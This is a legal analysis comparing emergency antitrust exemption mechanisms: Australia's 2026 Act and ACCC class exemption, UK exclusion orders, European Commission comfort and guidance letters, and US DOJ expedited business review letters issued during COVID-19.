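Ordinary authorisations cannot cover what companies have already done. Under the 2026 Act, however, the Treasurer can backdate a declaration and the ACCC can backdate the approvals that depend on it, though neither can backdate to before 1 April 2026.

Backdating helps companies that had to act before the paperwork was ready, such as a wholesaler that diverted a tanker on a Sunday night after calling a competitor. But acting first is risky. If the Treasurer makes no declaration, or the ACCC objects to what the company did, the company has broken the law and its application may have drawn attention to the breach.

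The explanatory memorandum claimed that backdating would benefit the public without harming it, but the Parliamentary Library observed that some people could in theory be worse off. For example, an independent distributor that lost business through an unlawful agreement may have a claim for damages, which a backdated exemption could remove. Australia's general law on legislative instruments gives such people some protection, because a backdated instrument does not apply to them so far as it would take away rights they held when the government registered it. That rule covers class exemptions but not individual authorisations, which are not legislative instruments. A company seeking protection for past conduct would therefore probably be safer with an individual authorisation.

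The publication rules are more troubling. The ACCC must keep a public register of emergency authorisations, with its reasons, but it can wait up to seven business days from the day the declaration ends before entering a decision. If the ACCC authorised an agreement on the first day of a six-month declaration, and the Treasurer extended the declaration twice by the full three months each time, the public might not learn of the authorisation for just over a year.

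The government's reason was that early disclosure during an economic shock may be against the public interest. This makes sense in some cases. If motorists learn immediately that suppliers have permission to ration diesel, they will fill their tanks and make the shortage worse. But few plans would have this effect for the whole life of a declaration, and the Act does not require the ACCC to show that a particular plan would. Customers harmed by a secret authorisation cannot ask the ACCC to revoke it or report breaches of its conditions, because they do not know it exists. The ACCC is free to publish earlier, and would be wise to unless it has a specific reason to wait.

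### The objections in Parliament

Opposition senators argued first that the Act was unnecessary. Senator Canavan, who led for the Coalition in the debate, cited the ACCC's review of its pandemic authorisations and said the regulator had often decided within 24 hours. He somewhat overstated its speed, because the review's figures exclude weekends, but a new statute seems unlikely to improve much on those times.

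The government replied that the existing process was too slow, but this was not true of interim authorisation. Mallesons make part of a better argument when they point out that each business or industry group had to apply separately in 2020. A class exemption can cover a small haulier or a fertiliser merchant that would never have hired a competition lawyer to apply. The ACCC could already issue class exemptions, but only through a long statutory process. The Act was much more useful for widening protection quickly than for speeding up individual decisions.

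Canavan also asked for an inquiry by the Senate's economics committee, which would report by 22 June. Failing that, he offered to question the ACCC that same evening. The Senate rejected his motion, and the bill became law in May. The Treasurer's first declaration came into force on 23 June, the day after the committee would have reported. Waiting for the report would still have caused some delay, because both Houses would then have had to pass the bill, but questioning the ACCC that evening would have caused almost none.

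The next complaint was that the power is too broad. The government had justified the bill by the fuel crisis, but a treasurer can use the power in any circumstances that seem exceptional and harmful enough. The explanatory memorandum defended this as necessary flexibility. That is fair, since a statute limited to fuel would be little help in a different kind of emergency, but it leaves the Treasurer's judgement and Parliament's willingness to overrule it as the main limits on the power.

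Canavan moved that the power to make declarations and the new class exemption power be repealed on 2 July 2026. The Senate voted this down too, so the power to make declarations is permanent, although individual declarations expire under the Act. The repeal would have ended that power nine days after the first declaration took effect. A later date, perhaps two or three years away with a review beforehand, would have been a stronger proposal.

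Backdating drew the harshest criticism. The ACCC was still investigating the big fuel companies, and several senators suspected that the government wanted to excuse what they had done. Senator McDonald said that it "smacks of a cover-up". The government pointed to earlier emergency laws with similar provisions, and the Senate rejected an amendment to remove the backdating. The dates allay much of the suspicion, because the ACCC announced its investigation on 19 March and nothing in the Act can excuse conduct before 1 April. An approval could still have covered conduct that continued into April, so the senators were right to ask about it. In the end, the first declaration went back no further than 23 June.

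The objectors won one change to the bill. As introduced, it let Parliament disallow the Treasurer's declaration but not the ACCC's class exemptions. The government argued that businesses needed certainty before they would do things that competition law normally forbids. Senator McKim of the Greens, whose party supported the bill, moved an amendment to let either House disallow a class exemption as well, and the Senate agreed. This gives companies less certainty, but a class exemption can suspend the cartel rules for a whole economy, so it seems reasonable that Parliament should be able to cancel one without also cancelling the declaration and every other approval that rests on it. The amendment did not cover individual authorisations, which may be kept secret, so Parliament still cannot disallow them.

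### The first class exemption

The Treasurer's declaration of 23 June covers disruption to global supply chains from the conflicts in the Middle East and disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The declaration was based on harm that was already happening, so the Treasurer did not need the precautionary part of the test. About a week later, the ACCC announced a class exemption that runs from 23 June to 22 December 2026. The exemption applies to "all sectors of the Australian economy", according to the summary on the ACCC's register, quoted by Australian Competition Law.

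The scope is very wide, and the ACCC compensated with tight conditions. GRC Report's trade press article *ACCC Uses New Emergency Powers for First Time Amid Middle East* (2026) describes them. For example, three fertiliser importers that wanted to share space on the few ships still sailing would proceed roughly as follows.

1. They tell the ACCC in advance that they intend to meet. If a federal, state or territory government has not called the meeting, they also need the ACCC's approval to hold it.
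2. A competition lawyer whom the ACCC has approved attends the meeting.
3. They report the outcome to the ACCC.
4. They submit any plan that comes out of the discussions and wait for approval before carrying it out.

If the importers want to do something outside the exemption, they can apply for an emergency authorisation instead.

The ACCC has described class exemptions under the Act as "automatic", and this one is in the sense that nobody has to apply to be covered by it. However, importers who organise their own meeting need the ACCC's permission twice, once to talk and once to act. How long this takes depends on how fast the ACCC answers. In 2020, an applicant for interim authorisation typically needed only one decision and waited two business days for it. The exemption works better for meetings that a government calls, since the companies can start talking without waiting for approval.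 That may be deliberate, because officials in the room make it harder for companies to move from discussing ships to discussing prices. The supermarkets' arrangement in 2020 also relied on a government taskforce.

The conditions also mean that the backdating has little practical effect. A company that met its competitors on 24 June could hardly have given notice under rules the ACCC had not yet announced, unless it happened to tell the regulator anyway.

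On 9 September the government registered the *Competition and Consumer (Exceptional Circumstances Class Exemption—Global Supply Chain Disruptions) Amendment* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), whose full title includes the words "Competition Code". The Code is a parallel version of the federal competition rules that the states and territories apply as their own law, and it covers some sole traders and partnerships that the federal rules do not. The title suggests that the ACCC was extending the exemption to the Code. If so, some smaller businesses may have had less protection between June and September than they thought.

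There is little public evidence so far of what companies have done under the exemption. The exemption can continue beyond 22 December only if the Treasurer extends the declaration or makes another, and the ACCC changes the exemption's end date or issues a new exemption.

### Exclusion orders in the United Kingdom

A British minister can exempt competitor agreements in one step, while Australia requires two. Under Schedule 3 of the Competition Act 1998, the Secretary of State can make an order excluding an agreement, or all agreements of a particular description, from the main UK prohibition on anti-competitive agreements. The minister must be satisfied that there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy" for doing so. The order can also treat the prohibition as never having applied. The minister does not need to declare an emergency first or get the consent of the Competition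 and Markets Authority, the UK regulator.

This threshold is worded more strictly than the Australian one, and the word "compelling" probably discourages casual use. But the minister only has to be personally satisfied that it is met, and public policy can include almost anything a government cares about. The Act does not require the minister to find that the exclusion will help with an emergency, or to weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Before 2020, ministers had used the power mostly for the defence industry.

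In March 2020 UK ministers made orders for groceries, for health services in England and for the ferries between the Isle of Wight and the mainland. An equivalent order for health services in Wales followed. Supermarkets could share information about stock, but not about costs or prices, and could pool staff and deliveries. Hospitals could share staff and facilities, and the ferry companies could coordinate their timetables so that the island kept a service when there were hardly any passengers.

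The dairy order, which ministers made in May, was more unusual because it let competitors agree to produce less, which is one of the things competition law exists to prevent. Cafes and restaurants had closed and farmers were pouring milk away, so the British government allowed dairy businesses to look for spare processing capacity together and to agree on temporary cuts in production.

Companies that relied on the groceries order had to notify the Secretary of State of each agreement within 14 days of making it, and the government kept a public register of what they reported. They could therefore act before reporting, whereas Australian companies under the 2026 exemption need approval before they carry out a plan. But the British register let outsiders learn about an agreement while it was still relevant. The groceries order had no fixed end date. The exclusion was to last until the minister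 published a notice ending it, so the government had to remember to do so.

The British route was slower than the Australian one. The British government announced on 19 March 2020 that it would relax the rules for supermarkets, and made the order on 27 March, backdated to the start of the month. The Australian supermarkets applied to the ACCC on 20 March and had protection by 23 March. For the eight days between the announcement and the order, British supermarkets had a minister's promise but no legal exemption, although few lawyers would have expected a prosecution.

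An exclusion order also removes only the UK prohibition. In 2020 the UK was still in the transition period after leaving the European Union, so Article 101 continued to apply to agreements that affected trade with member states, and British ministers could not suspend it.

Ministers used the power again in autumn 2021. In September, when drivers were queuing at petrol stations, they announced an exemption for fuel suppliers. In October, they announced another for suppliers of carbon dioxide, which the food industry uses for packaging and slaughter.

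### New Zealand's unused power

New Zealand had no interim authorisation before the pandemic, so in May 2020 its parliament gave the Commerce Commission, the competition regulator, a temporary power to grant provisional approval while it considered a full application. As far as the ACCC could tell, the power was never used.

Timing probably explains much of this. By May the strictest lockdown was over, and the Commission had already said in March that it did not intend to act against businesses that cooperated to keep essential goods and services available. Companies relied on that statement during the worst weeks, and those that had managed without formal protection had little reason to apply for it once the shops were filling up again.

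## Asking the European Commission for a comfort letter

Like New Zealand's regulator, the European Commission relied mainly on forbearance in 2020, but it also gave some companies its written view of their specific plans.

Before May 2004, companies notified their agreements to the Commission, and officials who saw no grounds for action could reply with an administrative letter saying so. These comfort letters lapsed when Regulation 1/2003 replaced notification with self-assessment.

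The Commission kept two narrower ways of reassuring companies. It could formally decide that an agreement did not break the law, but only on its own initiative and in exceptional cases, and it appears never to have done so, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). Under a 2004 notice, it could also give informal guidance on novel questions, but the conditions were so strict that no company ever received any, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). The comfort letter it sent to makers of generic medicines in April 2020 was its first in almost 20 years, according to *COVID-19*, a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

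### The Temporary Framework of April 2020

On 23 March 2020, the EU's competition authorities acknowledged in a joint statement that companies might need to cooperate to keep supplies moving. On 8 April, the European Commission published more detailed rules in its *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020).

The framework covered cooperation to supply and distribute essential goods and services that the pandemic had made scarce. Medicines and medical equipment were the main examples, but companies in other industries could also use it, for instance if they converted a production line to make something in short supply. It did not cover surpluses, such as the one in milk that led to the British dairy order, although the Commission said it might extend the framework to other kinds of cooperation.

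Some plans hardly needed clearance. A trade association or independent adviser could organise joint transport of ingredients, work out which medicines were likely to run short, and add up the industry's production and capacity figures. It could then ask manufacturers separately whether they could fill a gap. The Commission had no objection to any of this as long as no company's own figures reached its competitors.

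Exchanging commercially sensitive information, or agreeing which factory will make which medicine, is normally a problem under Article 101. During the pandemic, the Commission would accept such cooperation on three conditions.

1. It had to be designed to increase output in the most efficient way, and objectively necessary for that purpose, so as to address or avoid a shortage of essential products or services.
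2. It had to be temporary, lasting only while there was a risk of shortage or, in any event, only during the outbreak.
3. It could not go beyond what was strictly necessary to deal with the shortage.

Companies also had to document their exchanges and agreements and show them to the Commission on request. The Commission viewed cooperation more favourably if a public authority had encouraged or coordinated it. Where an authority had made an "imperative request" for companies to cooperate temporarily to meet an urgent need, the Commission stated that the cooperation "is allowed". It gave no legal reasoning, so a company relying on such a request would have been wise to get it in writing.

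The Commission told companies that met the three conditions that their cooperation "would not be problematic" under EU competition law or, given the emergency, would not be an enforcement priority. A customer who sues over the cooperation will lose if it is lawful, but may win if the Commission has merely treated it as a low priority and left it alone. A company could not tell from the framework which assurance applied to its own plan, so it had good reason to ask for a comfort letter.

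The Commission had set up a webpage and a dedicated mailbox through which companies could seek informal guidance on specific plans. It did not specify whether officials would answer by phone or in writing. A comfort letter was a separate, more formal step, and the Commission would issue one only "exceptionally and at its own discretion". The letters were for well-defined projects that had an EU dimension and needed to start quickly, especially where their legality was still in doubt. The framework did not entitle anyone to a reply or set a deadline for replying.

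### The letter to the generic drug makers

The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) is dated 8 April, the same day as the framework. The Commission sent it to Medicines for Europe, the generic drug makers' trade association, which had asked for it on behalf of its members and any other manufacturers that took part then or later.

Intensive care patients on ventilators need large amounts of sedatives, muscle relaxants, strong painkillers and antibiotics. Demand for these medicines had risen suddenly across Europe, and nobody knew where the outbreak would spread next. Hospitals and distributors could easily misjudge how much they needed, and precautionary orders in one place could cause shortages in another. Manufacturers acting separately might also all switch production to the same scarce medicine, leaving too little capacity for the others.

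The manufacturers therefore wanted to make some decisions together that they would normally make alone. With the Commission's letter, they could:

- build a shared model of demand and identify existing stocks and production capacity;
- move production and stocks to where they were needed, and possibly coordinate distribution as well;
- supply each other with active ingredients;
- agree which sites should switch to which medicines, and keep adjusting the plan as demand changed.

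The Commission concluded that "in the present exceptional circumstances" the plan did not raise concerns under Article 101. This is closer to an opinion that the plan was lawful than to a statement about enforcement priorities. But the Commission did not explain whether the plan fell outside Article 101's prohibition altogether or qualified for its exception for beneficial agreements, so a judge checking the reasoning would have had to reconstruct it.

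The manufacturers accepted four safeguards, including letting any pharmaceutical manufacturer join the cooperation and keeping minutes of every meeting. They had to send the Commission copies of their agreements, but not the minutes. The ACCC required more of Australia's fuel companies, which had to report on each meeting.

The third safeguard limited the exchange of confidential information to what was indispensable. The association or an outside firm would collect each company's figures and give the participants only combined totals. Totals can reveal that Europe is short of a sedative but not which factory should make more of it, so the Commission offered a "controlled forum" where manufacturers could discuss sensitive details when they had to. The Commission would also contribute information, involving the European Medicines Agency and national health systems where relevant.

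Finally, the cooperation had to end once the risk of shortages had passed, including shortages from a possible second wave. The Commission said it "may" tell the association when that had happened. It set no end date, so the manufacturers might have had to judge for themselves when to stop.

The letter did not cover discussions of prices. It also depended on participants not raising their prices by more than any increase in their costs justified. This condition is unusual because it restricts what each company does on its own. The wording did not limit the consequences to the company that raised its prices, so a competitor's unjustified increase could have put a manufacturer's protection in doubt even if that manufacturer had kept its own prices down.

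The Commission was closely involved in the plan it was judging. Its health department had asked the manufacturers to talk to each other, and the Commission would host and steer the discussions. The ACCC had a similar double role in the Supermarket Taskforce. This involvement probably made it easier to answer quickly, because the officials already understood the problem. The Commission consulted the national competition authorities before it replied, but the letter doesn't mention any consultation with the hospitals that would buy the medicines.

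The Commission replied two days after Medicines for Europe made its submission on 6 April, but their contact had begun earlier. The Commission acknowledged explanations that the association had provided "before and after" the submission. Companies and trade associations had been asking the Commission for guidance for weeks, and on 2 April two commissioners had written to producers urging them to increase production and work together. The cooperation that the Commission described as acceptable in the framework also closely resembles the association's plan, which suggests that officials had the plan in mind when they drafted the general rules. An applicant whose plan is new to the officials will probably wait longer.

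### The vaccine matchmaking event

Europe was short of vaccines by March 2021, so the Commission hosted an online event on 29 and 31 March to bring vaccine developers together with companies that had ingredients, equipment or spare production capacity. More than 300 companies from 25 member states took part, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 29 / 03 / 2021* (2021). They could arrange private 20-minute meetings, which neither the organisers nor uninvited companies could attend. Most participants operated at different levels of the supply chain, but some were direct competitors, including vaccine developers, so private meetings between them could raise competition law concerns.

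The two firms organising the event for the Commission, Ecorys and Sociedade Portuguesa de Inovação, corresponded with its competition department from 19 March. They received the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021) on 25 March, four days before the event began. The law firm Bristows wrote in its blog post *Will a new EU Commission comfort letter help address vaccine shortages?* that it "all happened quite quickly". The Commission had been faster with the drug makers, taking only two days after their formal submission, even though their plan was much riskier. But the six days here include contacts with the organisers as well as drafting, so they are probably a better guide to how long an applicant will wait.

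Companies could exchange confidential business information in any meeting only if it was indispensable for solving supply problems. Direct competitors could not exchange confidential information about their competing products, including prices, costs, sales, customer lists and expansion plans, and had to record the topics they discussed. The organisers had to keep a list of which companies had met and show it to the Commission on request.

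Competitors who thought they could not increase vaccine supply without exchanging confidential information had to ask the Commission for specific guidance at least 24 hours before the exchange. Two vaccine makers who realised on a Monday that they needed to compare production capacity could therefore have asked in time for a meeting on Wednesday. But asking did not by itself make the exchange acceptable, and the Commission did not promise to answer within 24 hours.

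The comfort letter covered the meetings, but not the deals that might follow. A vaccine developer that found a company to fill its vials had to assess for itself whether their contract was legal. The letter also did not cover competitors who wanted to do more than exchange non-confidential information. Much of what it did cover was probably lawful anyway. Its main practical value may have been to give the lawyers for more than 300 companies one short set of rules to work from. An announcement in EU Reporter of a later matchmaking event, for COVID-19 treatments, described the same letter as relevant guidance.

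### How far a letter protects a company

The Commission did not say in either letter how binding the letter was. The best available guide is its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), which created a similar document called a guidance letter. The notice does not apply to the pandemic letters, but there is little reason to think they gave companies stronger protection than a guidance letter would.

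| Who might act | Effect of a guidance letter under the 2022 notice |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Can still investigate, but will take the letter into account and in principle will not fine an applicant that relied on it in good faith |
| National competition authorities | Can consider the letter but do not have to follow it |
| National courts | Can consider the letter but do not have to follow it |
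| EU Court of Justice | Remains free to decide the question differently |
| Private claimants | Can still sue, because the letter does not affect their rights |

The assurance about fines is the most useful part of the letter, but applicants can lose it. The letter has no effect if the information they gave was materially inaccurate, and they cannot claim to have relied on it in good faith if the facts have since changed materially. In an emergency, the facts may change weekly. If demand for a sedative falls sharply in June, companies that agreed in April to increase production together may no longer be able to rely on a letter that assumed a shortage.

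The Commission can also modify or revoke a guidance letter where the public interest requires it, but it does not have to do so before investigating the agreement or imposing a fine. A company therefore cannot assume that a letter still in place protects it, and has to keep checking whether the facts match those described in the letter.

National authorities and courts apply Article 101 themselves. The Commission consulted the national authorities about both pandemic letters, so they probably would not have brought a case against the same conduct. A judge hearing a private claim would not have been consulted. Suppose a Spanish hospital group could show that the drug makers' plan had moved production away from a medicine it needed, and that it had to buy a more expensive substitute. It could sue for that loss. The drug makers could show the court the Commission's letter, which might well carry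 weight, but they would still have to persuade the judge that the plan was lawful. In Australia, authorisation would have barred an equivalent claim.

### Why there were only two letters

The Commission issued only two comfort letters in the almost 30 months the framework was in force, compared with the ACCC's 28 pandemic authorisations.

The small number may mean that European companies had little need for letters. The framework described acceptable cooperation in some detail, and companies could check doubtful points through the mailbox. They could also rely on the general exception for beneficial agreements. In its 2022 notice, the Commission maintained that its general guidance lets companies assess their agreements reliably "in the vast majority of cases". The number of letters also understates how many companies benefited, since one letter covered any medicine manufacturer that joined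 the plan and the other covered several hundred companies.

The Commission also seems to have been more sympathetic than in earlier crises. The competition law scholar Giorgio Monti (2020) contrasted its softer approach with its approach during the financial crisis, when the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, called for "tough love".

But the number may also be small because letters were hard to get. The Commission had already received several requests for guidance from companies and trade associations when it published the framework, and it issued one letter that year. Companies had no right to an answer. Asking also meant telling the authority that could fine them about a plan that might be illegal, so some lawyers would have advised against it.

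The number of letters does not show whether they were too hard to get, because it depends on both how many companies wanted one and how willing the Commission was to write one. The number of enquiries to the mailbox, and their outcomes, would be much better evidence. The letters' subjects are more revealing, since both concerned projects the Commission was already running. It had asked the drug makers to cooperate and was steering their discussions, and it hosted the vaccine event. Neither letter shows that companies with an urgent plan of their own and no official sponsor could have got one, and for those companies the process does seem too restrictive.

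### The 2022 notice as an emergency route

On 3 October 2022 the Commission withdrew the framework because the health crisis had eased and supply problems with essential COVID-19 products seemed to have ended, according to European Sources Online. The same day, it adopted the revised notice on informal guidance, under which companies can now ask for a guidance letter.

1. They can first discuss the request with officials, informally and in confidence.
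2. They submit the facts, their specific questions and their own view of how the law applies. They also explain why the questions are new and why a public answer would be useful.
3. The Commission may ask for more information and consult the national competition authorities.
4. It uses its "best efforts" to tell the applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do with the request.
5. If it decides to issue a letter, it agrees a public version with them, without their business secrets, and publishes it.

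To qualify, a request must raise a question that existing law and guidance do not answer clearly enough. Answering it publicly must also be useful, for example because the goods are economically important or because many other companies are doing something similar. An applicant that meets these conditions is entitled only to consideration, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) points out.

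The novelty condition does not suit emergencies very well. If four fuel companies want to divide up deliveries because tankers have stopped arriving, their plan is urgent, but market sharing is one of the oldest problems in competition law. Officials might accept an argument that it is unclear how the exception for beneficial agreements applies during a severe shortage, and the companies could easily show that fuel is important. But the Commission does not consider hypothetical questions, and it requires planning to have reached "a sufficiently advanced stage", which is hard to show early in a crisis.

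The notice also has no urgent procedure and no equivalent of interim authorisation. The "reasonable time" it mentions is for telling applicants what the Commission intends to do, and the letter itself has no deadline. Applicants can withdraw at any point, but the Commission keeps the information they have provided and can use it to start a case against them.

The Commission issued its first two guidance letters on 9 July 2025, nearly three years after it adopted the notice, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's article *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025). One answered a request from APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group. It concerned joint purchasing of electric container-handling equipment and common technical specifications for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport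 sector* (2025) and the Commission announcement republished by CDE Almería. The other let BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and ThyssenKrupp negotiate together for licences to patents on technologies such as 5G and Wi-Fi, according to Linklaters' *New EU guidance*.

These letters partly support the view that the Commission has become more approachable. Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*, a law firm commentary, describes a willingness in the Commission's recent cases to engage with companies "early and relatively quickly". But the letters concern long-term business plans involving patent licences and port equipment, and companies can wait months for an answer about those, so the letters are poor evidence of what the Commission could do in two days during a shortage.

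### Energy crises and the reform of Regulation 1/2003

The pandemic framework covered only shortages connected with COVID-19, so energy companies could not use it when gas was scarce in 2022. The Commission had withdrawn it by the time of the 2026 oil disruption. A European fuel company that wanted to cooperate with its rivals, as the Australian companies did in March 2026, would have had to rely on self-assessment, the 2022 notice or any special guidance the Commission was willing to give.

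Special guidance may be the most realistic option in a future emergency. Regulation 1/2003 leaves the Commission free to advise companies informally, and in 2020 the Commission set up the comfort letter procedure without new legislation. It could do so again, though companies would have no legal way to force it to. Judging by the pandemic letters, companies would be more likely to get a letter if they first persuaded a public authority to request and oversee their cooperation.

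The Commission is also revising Regulation 1/2003. A consultation it opened in July 2025 drew responses from 73 companies, law firms, associations and others, according to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026). The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to member states that November, lists the main aims as faster and more effective enforcement and better cooperation with national authorities and courts. Faster enforcement would not by itself give companies faster advice. They would need a provision for urgent guidance, preferably with a deadline and a clear statement of how far they could rely on the answer.

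The Commission planned to publish its proposal to revise the regulation in the third quarter of 2026 and expected member states to agree on it from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). It may have missed the publication date. The National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026), a law firm digest for September and October, lists new guidelines on the abuse of dominance among the main competition measures, but not the proposal.

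## Asking the US agencies for an expedited business review letter

Unlike European companies, American companies can ask for advice without raising a novel legal question. Under a regulation dating from 1968, the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice will examine a plan and reply with a business review letter. A reply normally takes months, but in March 2020 the Department offered to answer urgent requests about the pandemic within a week.

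### The ordinary procedure

The rules are in the Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, a regulation of about three pages. An applicant goes through these steps.

1. The companies write to the head of the Division and describe what they propose to do, in domestic or foreign trade. Every company that wants the letter to cover it has to join the request.
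2. They disclose everything relevant, including complete copies of their agreements and a written account of any oral understandings.
3. The Division asks for whatever else it needs and makes its own enquiries. It can also refuse to consider the request.
4. It states its intention, declines to give one, or takes some other position. Only a signed letter counts, so an official cannot clear a plan over the phone.

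The Department of Justice tries to reply to requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days if the applicants hand over a long list of material at the start, though it calls these times "targets, not deadlines". According to the Department's *What Is A Business Review?*, the members of a joint venture must name the venture's ten largest customers, supply their own business plans for the products concerned from the previous two years, and produce any document that discusses whether the venture is legal. Companies in the middle of a shortage would struggle to collect all this, let alone wait three months for a reply.

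The Department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, so the letter describes only the Division's own enforcement intentions on the day it is signed. The companies get no immunity, because the Division remains "completely free" to sue later if it comes to believe that the public interest requires it.

The letter does give applicants some reassurance about criminal prosecution. The Division has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to act, provided that the applicants had disclosed everything. It repeats this in its introduction to the procedure, which is copied on the patent law blog Patently-O (2013). Companies that give prosecutors their whole plan are unlikely to be running a secret cartel, so the record is less impressive than it sounds, but executives who could go to jail for a mistake will still find it valuable.

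The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, has a parallel procedure in which its staff give advisory opinions.

### The seven-day version

On 24 March 2020, 11 days after the President declared a national emergency, the Department of Justice and the FTC announced faster versions of both procedures. In their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, they said they would "aim" to resolve requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving all the information they needed. They promised only to respond "expeditiously" to other requests connected with the pandemic.

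Applicants to the Department could file by email. They had to explain how the plan related to COVID-19, who would take part, which products and places it covered and how long it would last. They also had to send any draft contracts, name the main expected customers and provide any information they had on competing suppliers. The Department would stand by its stated intention for one year, and companies could ask it to renew the letter if the emergency continued. The FTC kept its usual requirements and also required applicants to explain the link to the pandemic, according to Arnold & Porter (2020).

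Expedited review had a precedent in natural disasters, including Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. In 2012, the Department of Justice's *Introduction to Antitrust Division Business Reviews* already listed an expedited procedure for hurricanes, and by December 2020 its *Business Reviews* listed that procedure beside the one for COVID-19. Neither index gives the deadline for hurricane requests.

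The Department answered four groups of applicants under the pandemic procedure between April and July 2020.

| Applicant | Request | Reply | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson and four other medical distributors | 30 March | 4 April | 5 |
| AmerisourceBergen | 14 April | 20 April | 6 |
| National Pork Producers Council | 8 May | 15 May | 7 |
| Eli Lilly and five other antibody makers | 15 July | 23 July | 8 |

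These figures count from the date on each request, but the Department's seven-day target ran only from when it had complete information. Arnold & Porter warned at the time that the agencies often ask for more information, so companies were unlikely to get an answer within seven days of first contact. The letters do not show when each file was complete. The antibody makers' eight-day wait may still have met the target if they sent the last of their information after 15 July. The length of the pork producers' wait is also uncertain, because a footnote in the reply dates their request 3 May. If the Department had an earlier version by then, they waited 12 days.

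Makan Delrahim, who headed the Division, praised his staff for finishing "in days a review process that ordinarily takes many months", according to Law360's *DOJ OKs Medical Supply Partnership For COVID-19 Response*. The American applicants still waited roughly four to six business days, compared with a median of two in Australia, and got weaker protection.

The American procedure also offers no protection while the Department reviews a request, and the distributors did not wait for a letter. On 29 March, the day before they applied, a plane carrying nearly two million masks and gowns and over ten million gloves landed in New York under Project Airbridge, a government airlift that relied on their networks. The Department ordinarily reviews only conduct that has not started. Delrahim made an exception because of the national emergency, and did the same for AmerisourceBergen and the antibody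 makers. In a future emergency, a company that has already started cooperating can cite these exceptions but cannot count on getting one.

### Cooperation that a federal agency directs

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the federal response to disasters, and the federal health department had asked the distributors for help finding protective equipment and medicines. The companies wanted to look for new suppliers together, clear bottlenecks with existing ones, track demand, and speed up deliveries to places FEMA identified as hotspots. They would also help FEMA negotiate prices, but each would talk to the agency separately.

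Sending scarce masks to one city instead of another can look a lot like market allocation, which is illegal per se. The Department accepted such allocations because FEMA would make the decisions. Federal agencies are not subject to the antitrust laws, and courts have extended that immunity to companies, provided that an agreement with a federal agency or a clearly defined federal policy compels their cooperation and a federal agency supervises it. As Delrahim wrote in *McKesson Corporation, Owens & Minor, Inc., Cardinal Health, Inc., Medline Industries, Inc* (2020), the distributors would decide prices, output or allocations only at FEMA's direction.

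Some of the work did not fit this test so neatly. FEMA had asked for help in finding new suppliers, for example, without necessarily compelling anyone to provide it. Delrahim concluded that the benefits of such help in a pandemic outweighed "any hypothetical anticompetitive harm". The distributors also needed to talk when no official was on the call. The letter covered those conversations if they were necessary to carry out FEMA's directions and the companies kept to six safeguards:

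- they would cooperate only to further government policy;
- they would not use the cooperation to raise prices or to reduce output or quality;
- they would make all reasonable efforts to give sensitive information that an agency requested only to that agency, and not to each other;
- they would stop when the agencies no longer needed help with the shortages;
- they would then formally dissolve the collaboration and tell the Department in writing;
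- they would work out with the Department how to lock away any sensitive material they had produced.

Antitrust Division lawyers regularly attended meetings about the relief effort, so Delrahim could compare the companies' account with what his own staff had seen. This must have saved a good deal of time. It also meant that the Division, like the Australian and European authorities that year, was judging an arrangement it had helped supervise.

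AmerisourceBergen was working with the same distributors but had not joined their request, so it needed its own letter. *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (Chou, 2020), written by its chief legal officer, closely followed the first request and offered the same safeguards.

AmerisourceBergen's tasks included delivering hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, from the national stockpile. The government decided how much the company would receive and where the drug would go, and did not tell it what other distributors were doing. The company did not yet have a signed contract with FEMA or the health department, but Delrahim explained in *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020) that this did not matter because the stockpile programme was itself a clearly defined federal policy. An applicant can therefore request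 a letter before a contract is signed, but it must be able to cite an official programme.

### Hogs and antibodies

The pork producers had too many hogs because outbreaks among workers had closed packing plants. By 29 April, about 44 per cent of US pork-processing capacity was offline. A hog that weighs more than about 330 pounds is too big for the packers' equipment, and nobody will buy it. The National Pork Producers Council's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020) estimated that farmers would have to kill around 700,000 hogs a week. The council wanted to work with the US Department of Agriculture on an orderly way of doing this, and to share advice on methods and equipment with its members.

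In *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020), Delrahim cleared the plan for killing hogs because it contained no agreement among competitors to destroy their stock, which would have been an output restriction. He relied on the fact that each farmer would decide alone how many hogs to kill, and that only unmarketable hogs would be killed. Officials would tell farmers where to take the animals, and the trade body would pass on no competitively sensitive information. The Department warned that it would have serious concerns about an agreement to restrict output, even in this crisis, whereas British ministers let dairy businesses agree on cuts that same month.

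The antibody makers had the hardest case to make because no agency was directing them. Each was developing a COVID-19 treatment, and none knew whose would work. Preparing a factory to make a particular antibody can take several months, so they wanted to find spare capacity before regulators approved anything. One estimate put US demand at more than 25 million doses, which was nearly half the number of antibody doses of all kinds sold in the country in 2019 and more than any single manufacturer could have supplied.

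In *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*, their lawyer, Barnett (2020), asked for permission for the companies to exchange details of factories, manufacturing processes and raw materials. They would not discuss costs, prices or dealings with customers, and each would make its own investment decisions. Some of them competed in treatments for asthma and cancer, so they risked learning about each other's capacity for those products too. The Department read "total potential capacity" in the request to mean only the capacity that each company would consider making available for COVID-19 antibodies. In *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK* (2020), Delrahim judged the exchange under the rule of reason and found it likely to increase output and unlikely to lead to collusion.

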